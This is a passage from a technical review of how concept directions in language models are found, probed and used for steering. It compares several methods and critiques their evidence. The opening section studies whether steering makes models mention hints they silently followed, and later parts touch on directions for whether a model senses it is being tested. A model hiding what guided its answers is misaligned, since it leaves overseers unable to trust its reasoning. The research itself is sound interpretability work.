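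Steering reliably increased mentions of the hint only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models. With the professor's hint, steering raised the share of replies that mentioned it by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on a set of reasoning puzzles and 6 on graduate-level science questions. On the science questions, 22% of replies gained a mention and 16% lost one, a mix that a random perturbation might also produce. On MMLU, 29% gained a mention and only 3% lost one, which is better evidence that the direction had a specific effect.

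The source of the direction mattered much less than where the researchers applied it. When they moved a direction between datasets, its effect correlated at 0.97 with how well the test dataset's own direction worked on that dataset, but only at 0.22 with how well the moved direction worked on its original dataset. For directions moved between hints, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.11. The higher figures are somewhat inflated because both measurements use the same test questions. When the researchers used separate halves of the questions, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.41, though the smaller samples also make these estimates noisier.

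Alignment between directions didn't predict these effects. In Qwen-3.5 9B, directions from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, far above chance, but steering had little or no effect on two of the three datasets. In Gemma-3 12B, the puzzle and MMLU directions had a cosine of 0.04, but the puzzle direction increased mentions on MMLU.

That last comparison is imperfect because the puzzle direction came from layer 3 and the MMLU direction from layer 10, and the layers in between may have turned the first into something closer to the second. A comparison at a single layer avoids this problem. The researchers used gradient descent to find vectors that make the model likely to write a chosen sentence about considering the hints. On the science questions, these vectors were almost perpendicular to the differences of means, with cosines between −0.04 and 0.04, but had similar effects.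 Those effects were small, so this is good evidence that the directions can differ but weaker evidence that they have the same effect.

Steering lowered accuracy by at most 7 points and raised the share of looping or incoherent replies by 2 to 3 points on average. On MMLU, the model chose the suggested answer about as often as before, but the share of those choices made without mentioning the hint fell from 31% to 5%. On the science questions, that share hardly changed, so many of the new mentions came from replies that hadn't followed the hint.

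### Why similar directions can differ in effect

For a small push, the change in the model's score for an answer is approximately

*change in score = α (g · v)*

where g records how quickly the score changes with each entry of the activation. Gao and colleagues tested this kind of approximation on answer letters and found correlations of 0.83 to 0.96 between predicted and actual effects.

Suppose g is (1, 0, 0), so that only the first entry affects the answer. The directions (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) have a cosine of 0.2, but adding either one raises the score by 1. The directions (0.2, 1, 0) and (−0.2, 1, 0) have a cosine of 0.92, but adding the first raises the score by 0.2 and adding the second lowers it by 0.2. Cosine similarity weights every entry equally, whereas the effect on the score depends on the few entries that later layers respond to.

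The vector g also varies with the prompt, the layer and the model, so the same direction can work on MMLU and fail on science questions. The cosine between directions from two wordings doesn't show whether they will steer the model similarly.

### Successful steering and the model's own concept

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that successful steering can't show which direction the model itself uses, because a large family of vectors produces indistinguishable behaviour. They report that perpendicular perturbations barely changed the results across several models and traits. The formula above shows how this can happen. If u is perpendicular to g, then v + u changes the score exactly as much as v. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, u can vary in 3,999 independent directions.

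Steering can also work without any example of the concept. Gao and colleagues built a vector from the activation changes that most favour one answer letter over another. Although this vector does not represent what is taboo, it shifted answers towards that letter about twice as much as the direction computed from contrasting examples.

Steering is only one of the four tests, and the others can rule out many of the vectors that pass it. Suppose the concept lies along v = (1, 0, 0), formality lies along the second entry, and formality doesn't affect the answer. The vector w = (1, 2, 0) then steers as well as v, but its readings change whenever a paraphrase changes the formality. It is also worse for removing the concept. Projecting v out of the activation (1, 0, 0) removes the concept completely, but projecting out w gives (0.8, −0.4, 0), which keeps 80% of it.

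Removing a direction also tests what the model does with its ordinary activations, while pushing the activations hard along it may force the model into a state it would never reach by itself. The sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues studied comes closest to passing this combination of tests. Fitted on simple templates, it could flip a model's judgement of real film reviews, and removing it from another model eliminated most of the above-chance accuracy. The remaining accuracy suggests that even that model had some information about sentiment that didn't depend on the direction.

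## When one direction is not enough

When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction from a model, the model kept about a quarter of its above-chance accuracy. They may have fitted the direction slightly wrong, or the model may represent sentiment along more than one direction. Telling these possibilities apart requires an exact definition of a concept having a single direction, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.

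### One direction for reading and another for changing

Park and colleagues define a concept as anything that can change while everything else stays the same. They specify each concept with counterfactual pairs, which are output words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" for gender. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist.

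Let λ be the last layer's activation at the final token, and let γ(y) be the vector that the model stores for output word y. The model's last step is

*P(y) is proportional to e^(λ · γ(y))*

Gender has a linear representation if γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and all similar differences point the same way, along some direction g. The reading along g then determines the odds within any pair:

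*log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α (λ · g)*

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair.

To change only the gender of the output, a researcher has to add a direction that raises these odds but is perpendicular to the reading direction of every separable concept. Suppose the vectors have two entries, with "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 1), "King" at (0, 1) and "Queen" at (1, 2). The reading direction for gender is (1, 1) and the one for capitals is (0, 1). Adding (1, 1) to λ raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 2, but also raises those of "King" over "king" by 1. Adding (1, 0) raises the first by 1 and does not change the second. Reading and steering therefore need different directions even though the representation is linear.

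Park and colleagues calculate the steering direction as C⁻¹g, where C is the covariance matrix of the vectors for all words in the vocabulary. This relies on the assumption that separable concepts are uncorrelated in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. For the four words above, the formula gives (4, 0), which is the right direction.

The same matrix gives a replacement for the ordinary cosine, which training doesn't determine. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix and every λ by the inverse of its transpose leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can change the angle between two concept directions. This is one reason *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis a family whose members differ in which representations they treat as the same.

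Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including verb endings, plurals and translation. For each concept, they left out one word pair at a time, averaged the differences within the other pairs, and checked whether the left-out pair's difference pointed the same way. The left-out pairs matched the average direction much more closely than random word pairs did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. The French–Spanish direction separated Wikipedia text in the two languages, while the gender direction did not. Steering towards "female" after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

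One of the 27 concepts was the difference between a common word and a rarer synonym, such as "bad" and "terrible". Replacing common words with rarer synonyms therefore moves the output vector in a fairly consistent direction. The reading for any other concept is stable under these swaps only if that concept's direction is perpendicular to the synonym direction.

Most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under the new measure, and Park and colleagues take this as support for the measure. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this near-perpendicularity appears almost everywhere, even where it should not.

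### What pairs of single words leave out

This theory covers only the last layer and words that are a single token. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that no single word makes "The earth is flat" false, so truthfulness has no word pairs. A pair can also be ambiguous. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and their rank in a deck of cards. Averaging over many pairs reduces this problem, since "man" and "woman" have only the gender difference in common with "king" and "queen".

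Many concepts also have no opposite. Being about an animal has no natural opposite, and neither, as Lee and colleagues note, does being about the Golden Gate Bridge. Park et al. extended the theory to such concepts in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, using words from the lexical database WordNet. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) stresses how hard it is to write two whole texts that differ in only one concept. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that work with less perfectly matched texts.

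### A distribution of probe vectors

*Beyond Single Concept Vector* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single vector with a "Gaussian concept subspace". For each of 16 concepts, such as birds or towns, GPT-4o wrote 5,000 texts about the concept and 5,000 others. The researchers drew 1,000 of each at random, fitted a logistic regression probe, and repeated this 1,000 times. They calculated the mean and variance of each entry across the 1,000 probe vectors and sampled new vectors from the resulting bell curves, usually within one standard deviation of the mean.

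The fitted vectors had cosines of about 0.8 to 0.9 with one another, while the sampled ones had cosines above 0.93. The higher cosines follow from the sampling, although Zhao and colleagues present them as greater consistency. If two fitted vectors have a cosine of 0.85, restricting every entry to within one standard deviation of its mean should give vectors with a cosine of about 0.95, whatever they represent.

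The gain in steering is also doubtful. The researchers tried to turn angry film reviews into joyful ones, with GPT-4o grading the results. The best joyfulness score was 2.98 for the new method, 3.02 for one ordinary probe trained on all the data, and 1.80 for the difference of means. At its best setting, the new method produced somewhat more fluent text than the ordinary probe. But for steering, the researchers averaged the sampled vectors, so they were again using a single vector, close to the mean. Averages over wider ranges, up to five standard deviations, should be almost identical to that vector, yet at the same strength they scored as low as 1.68. Such large differences between nearly equal vectors suggest that the scores are very noisy.

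The main limitation for studying rewording is that all 1,000 probes were trained on texts from the same generated pool. Their spread shows how much the direction depends on which texts were drawn, but not how much it depends on GPT-4o's phrasing. Phrasing affected Noël's directions for whether a model is being tested far more than the choice of sample did.

### Words of several tokens and sets of synonyms

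In *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) extend Park and colleagues' theory to words made of more than one token. For most models, less than 1% of the entries in the multilingual version of WordNet are single tokens. Averaging a word's token vectors would lose their order, which matters because Gemma 2 splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish "mitad" (half) into "mit" and "ad". Valois and colleagues therefore represent a word as a frame, an ordered list of its token vectors.

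To build a concept, they take a set of synonyms from WordNet. The set for cars includes "car", "automobile" and the Spanish "coche". They pad the shorter words with zeros, add up the vectors at each position, and find the list of perpendicular unit vectors closest to the result. To compare two frames, they add up the dot products at matching positions, corrected with Park and colleagues' covariance matrix, and divide by the square root of the product of the two lengths.

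This is the only method here that puts synonyms and translations directly into the concept, and it produced more than 100,000 concepts without any training. The evidence that these concepts represent meaning is weaker. Over 99% of words had linearly independent token vectors, as the theory requires, but almost any small set of vectors is linearly independent in a space of thousands of dimensions. Words also matched their own concept frames better than random frames did. But each concept was built partly from the word being tested, and even four perpendicular vectors each have a cosine of 0.5 with their average. Leaving the tested word out of its concept, as Park and colleagues did, would have avoided this. Matching tokens by position is also questionable, because if a model splits "automobile" into "auto" and "mobile", the method compares "car" with "auto" alone.

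Frames can also guide what a model writes. At each step, the algorithm takes the model's few most likely next tokens and picks the one whose activations best match the concept. For "vegetarian", it would continue "I like" with "fruits" rather than "beef" or "football". Text guided from "man" towards "woman" did move towards "woman", but Valois and colleagues measured the movement with the same frame they had used to select the tokens.

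### The maximum-likelihood method

Nguyen and Leng return to a single direction but estimate it from whole prompts. They take pairs of contrasting prompts and subtract one activation from the other, then scale each difference dᵢ to length 1. They assume that the scaled differences scatter symmetrically around the concept direction μ, with a density proportional to e^(κ μ·x), where κ measures how tightly they cluster. The direction that makes the observed differences most likely is then simply their sum:

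*v = d₁/|d₁| + d₂/|d₂| + … + dₙ/|dₙ|*

The difference of means uses the same sum without the scaling, so one large difference can dominate it. For the differences (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 10), the unscaled sum is (2, 10) and the scaled sum is (2, 1). Scaling limits the effect of a single odd pair but doesn't remove a quirk that all the pairs share.

On TruthfulQA, with the same six example questions as Zou and colleagues, the method averaged 62.3% accuracy across three Llama 2 models, compared with 60.7% for PCA. On five other sets of questions, it gained between 0.3 and 5 points on average. Nguyen and Leng found that their direction was almost the same as the difference of means, so the scaling may have contributed little to these gains. They didn't report the accuracy of the difference of means. In their steering experiment, PCA moved the output away from "female" and away from capitals.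 PCA doesn't determine the sign of its direction, so both failures could be sign errors.

### A shared part and a part for each setting

The methods so far treat the example texts as one pool. Context-aided representation extraction (CARE), the method with which Karlekar and colleagues recovered harm and grammatical number from mixed styles, also uses a label for each example's setting, such as plain or role-play. It predicts the concept from

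*score = w · a + r · a + b*

where a is the activation, w is a direction shared by all settings, r is a direction specific to the example's setting and perpendicular to w, and b is a constant. Training fits all the directions together. It also requires each r to predict the label by itself, and can penalise w if its errors differ between settings. A researcher who doesn't know the setting of a new text can use w alone.

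In training, 95% of the examples in each setting had the same label. The table shows accuracy in percent after the researchers reversed this link between setting and label.

| Concept and model | Difference of means | Logistic regression | CARE, shared part | CARE, both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical number, GPT-2 (layer 10) | 6.0 | 19.2 | 84.5 | 85.9 |
| Grammatical number, Gemma-2B | 6.0 | 9.2 | 68.5 | 12.8 |
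| Grammatical number, Ministral-3B | 6.0 | 7.2 | 79.4 | 6.1 |
| Harmful requests, Gemma-2B | 44.0 | 46.5 | 81.5 | 43.4 |
| Harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B (layer 15) | 22.7 | 37.2 | 51.5 | 47.3 |

The shared part does far better than the ordinary directions, though on Qwen it only reaches chance. Adding the specific part often ruins the result, probably because r can learn the usual label in its setting. A probe that always predicted the usual label would score 5% here, close to the 6.1% on Ministral. The specific part is more useful for steering, where both parts together often worked better than the shared part alone.

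The shared part also transferred to a new dataset. On 400 prompts from the safety benchmark WildGuard, it classified 79.7% correctly in Gemma-2B, compared with 66.5% for the best competing method.

The main comparison omits a simple baseline that uses the setting labels to compute a difference of means within each setting and then averages the results. If style shifts harmful and harmless requests equally, the shift cancels exactly in each difference, so some of CARE's advantage may come from having the labels rather than from how it splits the direction. However, the competing methods that did receive labels performed much worse than CARE.

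### Days of the week in a circle

All these methods look for directions or sums of directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) describe features that need at least two dimensions. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its space splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A feature made up of latitude and longitude fails this test because the two can vary independently. They grouped SAE features with similar directions and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle.

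They then asked Mistral and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They replaced the starting day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the models get the starting day from the circle.

A linear search for "next", like that of Opiełka and colleagues, could fail if the model represents the days of the week as a circle. A researcher might look for a "next day" direction by subtracting the average activation of the seven starting days from that of the seven days that follow them. Both groups contain the same seven days, so the difference is exactly zero, even though the step from each day to the next is regular.

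A linear probe given only this circle has a similar limitation. A straight line can cut off any run of consecutive days, so the probe can pick out Wednesday or separate the weekend from the working week. But no line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. A more flexible probe could separate them, but *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that if a probe is flexible enough, its success may come from the probe itself.

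A successful linear probe can also mislead. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reports a simulation in which probes could recover a point's two coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained random network with about 100 units. The coordinates accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in that network's activations, while in a trained network they could account for 99%.

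Finding a circle doesn't establish that the model computes with it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle but adds them as ordinary numbers. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. This is compatible with Engels and colleagues' intervention, because that intervention changed the starting day but didn't show how the model counts from it.

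The circle may not be continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted towards Sunday, as if positions between the days represented times. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found shifts of similar size for phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty". Moving the activation up to halfway towards the next day changed Llama-3.1-8B's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it equally far off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. They conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states.

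Their last experiment bears on rewording because it measured how much the surrounding words move a day's activations. In ordinary web text, the surrounding words scattered each day's activations by 0.65 times the circle's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. When the researchers swapped the other six days into each excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations, the scatter fell to 0.23. Context had mostly moved the whole circle, leaving the days in nearly the same arrangement. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) suggests that this holds more widely, and that the relations among concepts are what stays stable. In a frozen reading that compares activations with a fixed threshold, a shift of the whole circle would look like a change in the concept.

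### What varied wording can and cannot fix

The simplest remedy for dependence on wording is to fit one direction on many wordings. Suppose the difference of means for wording i is c + s + qᵢ, where c is the concept, s is anything else that separates positives from negatives in every wording, and qᵢ is a quirk of that wording. Averaging over n wordings gives

*v = c + s + (q₁ + … + qₙ)/n*

If the quirks are unrelated and equally long, the length of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If s is also zero and the quirks are at right angles to the concept and to one another, Noël's cosine of 0.37 between framings implies that a direction from one framing has a cosine of 0.61 with the concept. Averaging ten framings raises this to 0.92, and averaging a hundred raises it to 0.99.

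Each wording also has to be equally common among positive and negative examples. In Karlekar and colleagues' training data, role-play made up 95% of one class and 5% of the other, so the difference of means included 90% of the shift that role-play causes. More examples in the same proportions would not have changed that share.

Even a direction free of quirks can give unstable readings, because a change in style can shift both positive and negative examples along it. As in the earlier example of formal tone, logistic regression can correct for such a shift only if the style varies in its training data.

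Adding more wordings does not remove s, which includes any confounder that paraphrases preserve, such as the topic. It only gives a more precise estimate of c and s combined. The directions from different wordings would also agree closely with one another, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that they represent c alone.
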